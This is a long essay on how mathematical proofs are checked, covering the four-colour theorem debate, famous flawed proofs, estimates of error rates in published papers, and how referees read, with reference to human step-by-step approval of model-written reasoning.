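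Wittgenstein distinguished proofs from experiments by what it means to repeat one and get a different result. A chemist who repeats an experiment and gets a new result may have learned something about the world. If she repeats a multiplication and gets a new result, she made a mistake in at least one of the attempts, because the result is part of what makes it that multiplication. Mostly Wittgenstein scholars discussed this distinction until mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-color theorem.

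### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Augustus De Morgan, a mathematician in London, was asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) recounts that the question came from Francis Guthrie, a former student of De Morgan's, who had been colouring a map of counties. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, with help from John Koch, proved in 1976 that four colours are always enough.

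Appel and Haken assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They compiled an *unavoidable* list of *configurations*, or arrangements of neighbouring countries, meaning that the smallest such map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that each configuration is *reducible*, meaning that no map containing it can be the smallest that needs five colours. Together these properties rule out a smallest such map, so no map needs five colours. Alfred Kempe had tried this strategy with only four cases in his failed proof of 1879. Appel and Haken had nearly 2,000 configurations and used more than 1,200 hours of computer time, which made a full check by hand infeasible.

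Appel recalled that at an early talk about the proof at Berkeley, people over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko published the best-known objection in 1979. He held that a proof convinces people, that they can survey it, and that someone could formalize it. He granted that Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and formalizable, but no mathematician had surveyed the computer's part or could do so in a lifetime. Mathematicians accepted that part because they trusted the machine, and their trust rested on empirical facts about hardware and programs. Tymoczko concluded that an experiment filled a gap in the proof. The four-colour theorem would then be the first theorem that people know only *a posteriori* (from experience), and mathematicians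 would have to change what they mean by "proof".

Tymoczko compared the situation to a story about Martian mathematicians, which Lamberov (2024) retells in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*. A brilliant Martian named Simon earns such authority that his colleagues start accepting whatever he says about mathematics, even that a famous conjecture is true, without asking for a proof. Tymoczko worried that a computer could come to play Simon's part.

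Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. On Teller's view, a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if a reader can't follow it, and so is a computer's proof that no one can follow. Someone who suspects an error in such a proof is doubting whether it is correct. Teller held that surveyability helps people find out whether they have a proof but isn't part of what makes something a proof.

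Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof had an empirical element but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a long calculation, by hand or by machine, must believe that no mistake occurred and that the result on the page is the one the calculation produced. These are beliefs about particular events, and experience supports them.

Tyler Burge argued that we can rely on a machine and still know its result *a priori*, meaning that our justification doesn't depend on experience. He had already argued that someone who remembers an earlier line of a proof doesn't thereby add a premise about her memory; memory just keeps the line available. In a 1998 lecture he extended this idea to other people and to computers. He held that we are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless we have reason for doubt. A known error rate over hundreds of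 steps is such a reason.

Stuart Shanker, applying Wittgenstein strictly, denied that Appel and Haken had proved a theorem and called their work an empirical solution to a problem. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only *a posteriori*, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

Much of this applies to stepwise approval, where the roles are reversed and people check the machine. A person who accepts a conclusion because reviewers ticked every step relies on facts about the reviewers, such as their competence and attention. By Wittgenstein's test, a review is an experiment, because a second panel can read the same text and return a different verdict. A review is also harder to repeat than the computer's work, since someone who doubts a review of 500 steps has to find new readers. Appel called his proof "easily replicable"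 because it applied a few straightforward algorithms over and over, and a reader who doubted it could program and rerun them.

### Local and global surveyability

Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" to mean both taking in a proof at a glance and checking it step by step. O. Bradley Bassler separated the two meanings in *The surveyability of mathematical proof* (2006). A proof is *locally* surveyable if a person can follow each move from one step to the next, and *globally* surveyable if a person can grasp how the steps together establish the theorem.

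Secco and Pereira agree with Lamberov that the four-colour proof is surveyable globally but not locally. A mathematician can understand why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, and can read the rules the computer followed, but cannot follow every case. Stepwise approval tends to produce the opposite situation, in which people have followed every step but perhaps none of them understands how the steps fit together.

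Lamberov describes an intermediate kind of surveyability, which he calls "mesoscopic" and credits to the philosopher Andrei Rodin. A person with this kind of understanding grasps a group of elementary steps as a unit, often with the help of spatial intuition. In knot theory, for example, one theorem states that any knot can be rearranged into a closed braid. A trained reader can follow part of its proof by imagining a strand moving around an axis, and that one movement stands for many lines of formal argument. Lamberov hopes that some newer formal languages, whose rules have a geometrical meaning, will let people read computer-checked proofs in this way, but he thinks the connection needs more study. This suggests that the best unit for stepwise approval may be larger than a single inference, as long as a reader can grasp it as a unit.

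In *The Surveyability of Long Proofs* (2009), Edwin Coleman argues that length is not a special problem, since almost every theorem has a long proof once one counts everything it depends on. Mathematicians have distributed these proofs over a written archive, in pieces that a person can survey. This is a good argument for dividing a model's chain into lemmas. But other mathematicians have often read, taught and reused the pieces in the archive for their own purposes, whereas forty new lemmas that a model writes for a single theorem have no such history of use.

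The lack of a global view is a more serious problem when several people divide the reading. One team might check that every configuration on its list is reducible, while another checks that every candidate map contains a configuration from its own list. If the second list includes a configuration missing from the first, both teams can be right about everything they approved, and the theorem is still unproved. One person reading both parts might also miss the difference, but would at least have both lists to compare.

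### Does certification need the whole?

One way to address the missing configuration is to add a step stating that the two lists match, and have someone approve it. Similar steps could state that the cases cover every possibility, that a term keeps the same meaning throughout, and that the last line is the theorem the author promised. This would catch many errors that people who each check separate steps now miss.

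But it can't replace the final inference. In an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts an argument's premises but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down that it follows from them. The tortoise accepts this line too, then demands another stating that the conclusion follows from the premises *and* the new line, and so on without end. Lasonen-Aarnio uses the same regress to show that deducing one claim from another can't always require a further premise linking the two. Someone eventually has to draw the conclusion, and if every reader sees only a fragment, that person may be an administrator who counts the approvals.

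People who think certification doesn't need a global view can cite formal proofs. Under the definition Nesterov credits to Hilbert, a sequence is a proof if each entry passes a local test, so a program can establish that the steps suffice without anyone understanding the idea behind them. Teller's reply to Tymoczko fits this view because, on his account, whether something is a proof doesn't depend on whether anyone understands it.

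Others think a proof doesn't serve its purpose if no one understands it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it, which includes helping them understand mathematical structures. They cite Kenny Easwaran's idea that a proof should let readers come to know the result without relying on the author's word. They also cite Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians develop their methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

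Rav's oracle helps separate understanding from certification. An engineer who needs to know whether a theorem is true would be happy with it. Mathematicians would lose understanding, but the oracle's answers would be no less reliable. So these arguments give mathematicians a reason to want more than certification, but they don't show that certification requires a global view.

A remark by the mathematician Yuri Manin, which Weatherall and Wolfson quote for another purpose, comes closer to showing this. Manin observed that, apart from plain mistakes, inadequate definitions are usually the hardest part of checking a proof, and that readers are more troubled by not knowing what an author means than by not seeing whether it is correct. If he is right, a reader given ten steps out of 500 may be unable to judge even those ten, because the definitions and their purpose are elsewhere. The local surveyability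 of an argument in ordinary prose, then, depends partly on a wider view of the argument.

The disagreement also depends on what "global" means. Secco and Pereira connect it with grasping that the steps are sufficient for the theorem, while Lamberov connects it with understanding the proof's structure and general idea. Certification requires some check that the steps are sufficient. A kernel can check this for a formal proof without understanding anything, but a person has to check it for a chain in prose, and it is hard to see how she could do that without following the structure of the argument.

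Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, seek a compromise between traditionalists, who reject proofs that no human mind can understand, and "accelerationists", who are willing to let machines lead. They propose that every proof should come with reduced versions, each small enough for a particular checker and close enough in meaning to the original. A checker would see one fragment in full, with cryptographic hashes in place of the rest. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it almost certainly changes if the text does. A reader could use it to confirm that the section she skipped is exactly the one her colleague approved. But the hashes would still match if she and her colleague understood a definition differently.

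## Historical cases: wrong proofs that passed and long proofs that were hard to check

Mathematicians have approved long arguments for centuries, and some later turned out to be wrong. These cases show what kinds of error get past careful readers and how long those errors can go unnoticed. They are much less useful for estimating how often this happens, because nobody keeps a list of the proofs that readers judged correctly.

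### Kempe's two exchanges

Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published his proof of the four-colour theorem in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879. One of the journal's editors, William Story, read it closely enough to add a note tidying up some special cases. No one objected to the main argument for eleven years.

Kempe considered the smallest map that would need five colours, if one existed. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so he picked such a country, C, and removed it. The rest of the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. He then put C back. If C's neighbours use at most three colours, C can take a remaining one, but if they use all four, no colour is left for C.

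Suppose C has four neighbours: red to the north, green to the east, blue to the south and yellow to the west. The northern neighbour and all the countries that can be reached from it by passing only through red and blue ones form what mathematicians now call a *Kempe chain*. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain never gives two bordering countries the same colour. If the chain does not reach the southern neighbour, the swap turns the northern one blue, and C can be red. If it does, the chain and C form a ring that separates the eastern neighbour from the western one. A green and yellow chain can't cross that ring, so swapping green and yellow in the eastern neighbour's chain leaves the western one yellow, and C can be green.

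All of that is correct. The mistake is in the case of five neighbours. Going clockwise, let their colours be:

1. red
2. yellow
3. red
4. green
5. blue

If the yellow-green chain from 2 doesn't reach 4, or the yellow-blue chain from 2 doesn't reach 5, a single exchange frees yellow for C. If both chains reach their targets, the yellow-green chain closes a ring that separates 3 from 5, so Kempe could exchange red and blue in the chain starting at 3, which turns 3 blue. The yellow-blue chain closes a ring that separates 1 from 4, so he could exchange red and green in the chain starting at 1, which turns 1 green. None of the neighbours is now red, so C can be coloured red.

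Either exchange alone keeps the colouring legal, but Kempe needed both. The rings both pass through 2, and they may cross at another yellow country. If they do, a blue country in the chain from 3 can border a green country in the chain from 1. The two exchanges turn both countries red, so the colouring is no longer legal. Making the exchanges one after the other doesn't help, because the first may break the yellow-blue ring by turning part of it red, and the chain from 1 may then reach 4.

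Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890 with a map of 25 countries on which Kempe's method fails. The map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refutes Kempe's step but not the theorem. Thomas shows in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that one exchange of colours is always enough when five are available, so Kempe's method does prove that no map needs six colours.

The faulty step resembles the one in the horse proof. A reader who sketches the two chains will probably draw them leaving 2 in different directions and never meeting again, and the argument works in that picture. But the second exchange also depends on an unstated premise, that the yellow-blue ring still exists after the first exchange. Kempe had shown only that it exists in the original colouring. A reader who checked each exchange separately would approve both. To catch the mistake, the reader had to check whether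 the first exchange had changed anything that the second one relied on.

### Dehn, Plemelj and Voevodsky

Max Dehn's lemma, from 1910, states that if a disc in three-dimensional space passes through itself, but not at its edge, then some other disc has the same edge and doesn't pass through itself anywhere. Dehn tried to prove this by cutting the disc where it crosses itself and joining the pieces up differently. In 1928, according to the history archive MacTutor, Hellmuth Kneser showed that the proof had a serious gap, because the cutting and joining didn't deal with every pattern of crossings. Kneser used the lemma to prove a result of his own in a lecture that September (Hofmann and Betsch, 2025, *Hellmuth Kneser*).

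According to Rowe's *Max Dehn and Helmut Kneser in 1929*, B. L. van der Waerden remarked soon afterwards, in a report on research in the field, that the gap had long been known. If he was right, some topologists knew that the proof was defective while others went on building on it. Dehn seems to have begun to suspect that his lemma was false, and he drew a pattern of crossings that might have refuted it. In 1935 Ingebrigt Johansson showed that no disc could have that pattern. Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957, and Shapiro and Whitehead gave a simpler proof in *A Proof and Extension of Dehn's Lemma* (1958).

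Josip Plemelj's solution of Hilbert's 21st problem was accepted for much longer, and its result turned out to be false. If one follows the solutions of certain differential equations around a point where the equations break down, the solutions come back changed. David Hilbert asked whether, for any list of such points and any consistent set of changes, there are equations of a well-behaved type, now called Fuchsian, that produce exactly those changes. Plemelj answered yes in 1908. He constructed equations of a slightly wider type and argued that he could convert them into Fuchsian ones. The conversion works if at least one of the matrices that describe the changes can be put into diagonal form, but Plemelj hadn't assumed this. In 1989 Andrei Bolibruch found a case where no such Fuchsian equations exist. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* recounts that Plemelj died in 1967 still believing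 he had solved the problem.

The blog The Universe of Discourse (2008) complained that Kempe's proof was a poor example of mathematical error, since the theorem was true after all, and asked for a false statement that people had believed for years because of a bad proof. Plemelj's claim, which was accepted for 81 years, is a good candidate.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described his own mistakes in the lecture *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014). He begins with a paper he wrote in 1992 and 1993, on which he and two colleagues based their approach to motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to the solution sets of polynomial equations. From 1993 on, several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999 and 2000, he lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked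 every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published a corrected argument in 2006.

This is the clearest case on record in favour of stepwise approval. One reader's check of each step led to the discovery of an error that seminars had missed for about seven years. Voevodsky's explanation is that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". Perhaps none of the many people who had approved the paper had approved that step.

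Voevodsky's other story is about a paper he published with Michael Kapranov in 1989. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument implying that its main result was false. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so the mistake could equally have been in his own argument. Other researchers quietly stopped using the result, but nobody pressed Kapranov and Voevodsky about it. Voevodsky remained sure that he was right until the autumn of 2013.

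### How the errors came to light

People may discover that a proof is wrong when they reread it and find the bad step, find a counterexample to its conclusion, or notice that the conclusion contradicts another result they believe. The table sorts the cases above, along with two others, by how the error was discovered.

| Claim | How long it stood | What exposed it | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
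| Kempe, four colours (1879) | 11 years | Rereading | Yes |
| Dehn's lemma (1910) | 18 years | Rereading | Yes |
| Voevodsky's key lemma (1992–93) | About 7 years | Rereading | No, but a weaker lemma was enough |
| Plemelj, Hilbert's 21st problem (1908) | 81 years | Counterexample | No |
| Security proof for OCB2 (2004) | 14 years | Counterexample | No |
| Vassilev-Missana, an identity for primes (2016) | About 5 years | Counterexample | No |
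| Kapranov and Voevodsky (1989) | 9 years until challenged, 24 until Voevodsky agreed | Conflict with another result | No |

OCB2 is an encryption method that became an international standard. Its designer, Phillip Rogaway, published a proof that it was secure. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu reported an error in the proof and practical attacks on the method. Bernstein includes the case in his running list of mistaken proofs. Most people who relied on the proof cared about its conclusion and could not check the proof themselves.

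In *Some instructive mathematical errors*, Brent (2021) describes how he found the mistake in Vassilev-Missana's paper, which had appeared in a refereed journal. Another mathematician had sent him a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that used the paper's reasoning. Brent put 2 into the identity on which both arguments depended and got 1.2158542 on one side and 1.2230397 on the other. He could also see by hand that the two sides treat 30 differently, because it has three distinct prime factors. Neither check required finding the faulty line in the derivation, and either would have taken a referee very little time.

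A counterexample can only expose a false conclusion. When the theorem is true, an error in its proof goes unnoticed until somebody reads the bad step with enough suspicion, which may be why Kempe's and Dehn's errors weren't found until readers like Heawood and Kneser came along. A counterexample also doesn't show which step is wrong. This hardly matters if the counterexample is simple, but if it is as intricate as Simpson's, people have two long arguments with opposite conclusions and may choose between them by reputation. Voevodsky thinks this is partly why people kept trusting his paper.

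Conflicts between results seem to be common in some areas. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes five footnotes from one page of Thomas Jech's 1973 book on the axiom of choice, three of which report a contradiction with a result another mathematician had announced. Sometimes mathematicians contradict their own results. According to Gordon's *3-Dimensional Topology up to 1960* (1999), James Alexander apparently announced a theorem about spheres in three-dimensional space, didn't publish it, and later constructed counterexamples, including the now-famous horned sphere.

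Few of the readers who found errors were simply checking a proof step by step. Kneser found one while using the lemma. Donald Knuth was revising a textbook when he found errors in a paper on the subject that Brent himself had published in 1976. Other people had cited the paper, but the errors had gone unnoticed for 21 years. Edvard Phragmén was a sub-editor preparing Henri Poincaré's essay on the motion of three bodies for the printer, and he kept asking Poincaré about passages he found hard to understand. Charles Hermite, Karl Weierstrass and Gösta Mittag-Leffler had awarded the essay a prize from the king of Sweden and Norway. In December 1889 Poincaré admitted that his proof of the solar system's stability was invalid. The journal had already printed the essay, and Mittag-Leffler had to recall the copies. The corrected version was about twice as long and contained the first description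 of what we now call chaos.

Phragmén was far less eminent than the judges, but he had to work through every passage and could question an author who was obliged to reply. A person approving steps can question a model in the same way, but an answer is useful only if that person would notice if it were evasive or mistaken.

### Proofs too long for their readers

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a series of lectures in Cambridge. Nick Katz found a gap while refereeing the manuscript. Earlier that year Wiles had taught a graduate course at Princeton on this part of the argument, largely so that Katz could check it, and Katz had noticed nothing wrong. As a referee he worked through the manuscript line by line and sent Wiles a question whenever he couldn't follow, until one of the answers failed to satisfy him. Katz missed the error in the lecture course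 but caught it in the written version, so it is hard to assign a reader a single miss rate.

Wiles spent about a year trying to close the gap, first alone and then with Richard Taylor. By September 1994 they had nearly given up. Then, while working out why his method failed, Wiles saw that he could use it to revive an approach he had abandoned three years earlier. The corrected proof appeared as two papers in 1995.

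The manuscript was about 200 pages long, and a handful of referees could divide it between them. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups takes up more than 10,000 pages, spread over several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are of whole numbers, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But one class of groups, called quasithin, depended on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually dealt with the quasithin groups in their own 1,221-page proof, published in 2004.

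Someone who had correctly approved every published step in 1983 would still have been wrong to accept the theorem, because part of the proof was missing and no reader of any one article was responsible for noticing. This is the same problem as that of the two teams with different lists of configurations, but here it happened to real experts and took about twenty years to fix. Gorenstein had a better overview of the proof than almost anybody, and he was still mistaken about the state of one piece.

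The *Annals of Mathematics* tried and failed to certify Thomas Hales's long proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, completed the proof in 1998, with 300 pages of mathematics and about 40,000 lines of computer code. The journal appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. The journal published it even though the editor, Robert MacPherson, had written to Hales that the referees had not been able to certify it and never would be, because they had "run out of energy".

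The referees' statement that they were 99% certain is in a sense a certificate, but its basis is unclear. There is no record of how often panels that are 99% certain turn out to be right, and a panel too tired to continue has only its general impression of the parts it has read. The estimates of human checking in the previous sections assumed that the miss rate stays constant from the first step to the last. In a proof this long it evidently did not, and the referees stopped before they had checked the whole proof.

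Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof of the conjecture, which he expected to take about twenty years of work. More than twenty people contributed, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and they finished in August 2014. During the project, Hales and several colleagues published a list of errata for the original proof, none of them fatal. The referees had therefore been right about the theorem, although the text they approved contained mistakes.

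Thomas and three colleagues set out to verify Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, but they soon gave up and found it more useful to write a new proof.

Sometimes experts study a proof closely and still disagree about whether a step is valid. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix studied it, discussed it with him, and concluded that there was no proof. Mochizuki disagreed and published it in a refereed journal where he was editor-in-chief. Brent wrote in 2021 that its status was unclear. An approval process would have rejected this proof if a single objection were enough to reject a chain, but accepted it if the author could overrule objections.

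### How often published proofs are wrong

In 1935 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of about 500 errors by some 330 mathematicians, many of them famous. It is good evidence that eminent mathematicians make errors too. It doesn't provide an error rate, however, because it doesn't record how many proofs these mathematicians published or how many other errors Lecat overlooked.

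In *Errors in Proofs*, Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for more rigorous proofs, considered the 51 reviews that the Berkeley mathematician George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. Unlike most reviewers, Bergman read the papers carefully. Lamport judged from the reviews that exactly a third of the papers contained an incorrect statement that the author had believed to be correct. In another note, he describes these as serious errors rather than easily corrected mistakes.

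Suppose, for illustration, that each of those papers had 100 steps and that errors were independent. A residual error rate of about 0.4% per step would then leave an error in a third of the papers, and a 500-step chain with that rate would be sound about 13% of the time. These figures are fairly close to those for the hypothetical reader in the earlier calculations. But the count is based on one reader, 51 papers and Lamport's judgement of what the reviews meant, and Bergman may have missed some errors.

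Other estimates are even rougher. Richard Hamming recalled Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, saying that most new results in the papers were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, which repeats this remark, also mentions a mathematician who thought about 1% of papers were seriously flawed.

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, published a much larger search. Tim Gehrunger, one of its five authors, describes the method in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post their manuscripts, and looked for explicit counterexamples. The study then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

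| Worst finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording fails literally, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The percentages in the bottom row correspond to 39 papers and 2 papers. If the later papers had the same rate of major errors as the earlier ones, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding two or fewer, so the drop is probably real. Its size is uncertain, since two cases in 137 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5%. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that more of the recent papers may be partly AI-generated, and that errors in such arguments may be harder for a model to detect.

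The search for counterexamples can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem. It would have found nothing wrong with Kempe's paper, because no map needs five colours, and it would also have passed Dehn's. It can miss false theorems too, if their counterexamples are hard to write down. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured a bound on a certain sum over whole numbers, and Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without producing a number at which the bound fails. The search also misses false lemmas used to prove the main theorems, because it checks only the theorems themselves.

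Overcounting is also a risk. A counterexample may work only because the author took a condition for granted and didn't write it down. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which studied how language models attack published conjectures, found some counterexamples so simple that the model had probably misread what the authors meant. Several were graphs with five points, and one was a graph with a single point, which the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". MathArena's category for clear intent is meant to catch such cases, but deciding whether a theorem is false or just loosely worded takes judgement.

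These figures also don't measure how well referees check. Papers on arXiv need not have been refereed, and a journal may later correct or reject them. Lamport's figure of one third counts published papers with any serious error, while MathArena's 6% counts manuscripts with badly false main theorems. The two samples come from different decades and fields, so dividing one figure by the other gives at most a hint that roughly one flawed paper in six has a false central claim.

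### What the famous cases can and cannot support

These cases don't show whether experts approve wrong proofs often or rarely. We know about Kempe and Plemelj because they were wrong. The many correct proofs from 1879 get less attention, so even a hundred known failures would be compatible with a very low error rate. But many errors may also be missing from the record. Famous claims attract readers who want to use, simplify or generalize them, and those readers find mistakes, while an error in a paper that three people have read may never be noticed. Lamport's small count is better evidence of the error rate than all these anecdotes, because Bergman read the papers before anyone knew which of them were wrong.

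On an optimistic reading, mistakes in proofs rarely matter because the theorems tend to be true anyway. The best anecdote for this is about Hilbert's collected papers. The editors found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. As Gian-Carlo Rota told the story, she could repair everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis. Wiles, Dehn and Kempe also gave flawed proofs of theorems that turned out to be true.

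Yet "repairable" covers very different things. Brent distinguishes errors that someone corrected, as with Poincaré and Wiles, from proofs that could not be repaired, as with Kempe, though a different proof later succeeded. Dehn's lemma went 47 years without a correct proof, and the four-colour theorem got one 97 years after Kempe's paper. In the meantime, Kempe's proof gave nobody a good reason to believe the theorem, even though the theorem was true. Even a successful repair can be difficult. Soon after Spencer Bloch's influential 1986 paper on algebraic cycles appeared, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. Voevodsky recalls that the new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument, didn't become public until 1993, and took many more years to be accepted.

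Errors in proofs are easier to find when the theorem is false, because a counterexample is easier to recognize than a subtle gap. Flawed proofs of true theorems are therefore probably underrepresented among known errors. If so, the share of flawed proofs with true conclusions is higher than the known cases suggest, and so is the total number of flawed proofs.

More recent evidence comes from authors' own corrections. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers, posted to arXiv between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later announced that they had fixed a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. The collection can't be used to estimate an error rate because every paper in it contains an error, and it omits papers whose authors never noticed or never admitted a mistake. In describing how the errors affected their results, one author reports that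 "the main results are unchanged", while another says that an error affects the main result, "and we do not know whether it is true".

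## Interviews and surveys: what referees do when they check a proof

Journal refereeing is the closest thing mathematics has to a formal approval process. An editor asks a referee to check a proof before publication, and several of the flawed proofs described so far had passed this check. Sociologists, philosophers and education researchers have asked editors and referees what the check involves, and few described a referee approving every step.

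### Four studies

Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a short questionnaire to 27 journal editors and received 13 replies. Six editors thought a referee should check all proofs in detail, five thought checking some was enough, and two gave no answer. One of the six added that checking some would realistically be enough. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61% among editors of top journals and 43% among editors of mid-level ones, but at most four people contributed to each of those two averages. The questionnaire didn't define "a good job", so nobody can convert these estimates into a rate of missed errors.

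For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians in top American departments, including 54 who answered questions about how they had refereed papers. Those referees disagreed about whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about how they referee and found that they typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious.

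The largest study is Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024). He interviewed 87 journal editors and eight members of publishers' staff, and collected 100 referee reports on correctness, 120 shorter opinions on papers' importance, and 50 emails. In a second article from the same project, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2024), he notes that 70 of the 111 journals his editors discussed were in the top quarter of a ranking. His findings are therefore better evidence about prestigious journals than about obscure ones, where some interviewees suspected that referees hardly check at all.

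### How a referee reads

Top journals often begin by asking a senior mathematician whether a paper would be important if it were correct. One editor expected this to take between one and five minutes. If the answer is favourable, a less famous and often younger mathematician checks the proofs. Usually only one person does this, because the work is so slow that editors are reluctant to ask a second. Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, though some recalled spending 50 hours, and one had done nothing else for about six weeks. Nine hours on a proof of 500 steps is about a minute per step, including the time spent learning the definitions.

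Many interviewees said they do not read line by line. One explained that a referee who did so would lose sight of the argument as a whole. Instead, they look for the proof's overall structure and sort its parts into those they could probably prove themselves and those they have no idea how to prove. They spend most of their time on the second kind and may never check the first. Experts on a well-known problem often know in advance where the difficulty must lie, because they have been stuck there themselves. One said he would open a 70-page paper at page 37.

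Referees also slow down when something looks wrong. A lemma may not fit with what they know about the area, or a result may seem too strong for the methods used to prove it. The writing can also make them suspicious. One interviewee said that when a paper suddenly becomes careless or changes its level of detail, he would want someone to check every word from there on.

If nothing looks wrong, a referee may trust the rest of a paper because the beginning is good. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part" because it was plausible. He treated the first part as a sample of the author's care, but a sample can easily miss a single bad step.

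The author's reputation also affects how closely referees read. They check a recent PhD's paper more strictly than one by somebody whose results have held up for decades. They limit this trust to the areas where the author has proved reliable, and read more closely when a specialist writes in another field. Authors can also become known for sloppiness. But referees differ in how much weight they give to reputation. In the survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 39% of the experienced referees agreed that a trusted author's name often makes them very confident in a proof they are refereeing, and 41% disagreed.

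Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, describe an experiment that tested whether an author's name makes an argument more persuasive. Researchers gave 190 mathematicians the same argument and told half of them that it came from a textbook by the eminent mathematician J. E. Littlewood. That half rated it more than 17 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. But the argument wasn't a proof, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used actual proofs, perhaps because those were simple enough for readers to judge on their own.

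### Gaps and mistakes

Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. Much more often they report a gap, and at that stage they usually can't tell whether the proof is wrong, the author left out something routine, or they missed something themselves. One referee wrote in a second report that he no longer knew why he had objected to a proof the first time.

The philosopher Don Fallis, whom Geist and colleagues discuss, distinguishes two kinds of gap. In an *enthymematic* gap, the author has worked out the details but omitted them for brevity. In an *untraversed* gap, the author has never directly verified that the later claim follows from the earlier ones. Both look the same on the page, so the referee has to ask. Most authors can supply the missing argument. Occasionally the referee's question reveals a serious problem, as when Nick Katz asked about Wiles's proof, and sometimes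 an author fills one gap and opens another elsewhere.

Some disputes can go unresolved because the author is convinced that the proof is complete, while the referee is unconvinced but can't point to an error. One editor couldn't find anyone willing to give an opinion on a paper, then learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but hadn't found the mistake. A form with a box to tick beside each step couldn't have recorded their doubt, because nobody could attach it to a particular step.

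Referees seldom approve every step of a proof, so the generally good reputation of published mathematics is weak evidence of how well stepwise approval works. It is better evidence for a different method, in which an expert starts with the whole argument and then chooses which steps to check closely.

Even this description comes mostly from what mathematicians say about themselves, and Inglis and Alcock (2018) give a reason to be cautious about such accounts. In one survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it properly. But *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* reports that tracking experts' eye movements over whole research papers and the proofs in them revealed no evidence of skimming. Greiffenhagen's collection of referee reports is firmer evidence than memory, although it contains only what his interviewees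 chose to share. Reports also record only the problems referees noticed, and none of the four studies measured how many errors referees missed.

### Is one referee enough?

The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson concluded in a 2008 opinion piece that "the literature is unreliable". Granville quotes his account of the ideal, in which each line of a proof is a simple consequence of earlier lines or earlier theorems. In practice, Nathanson wrote, most papers in most refereed journals aren't really refereed. Someone reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems all right. Nathanson often found mistakes in published articles, and he considered it irrelevant whether he could fix them.

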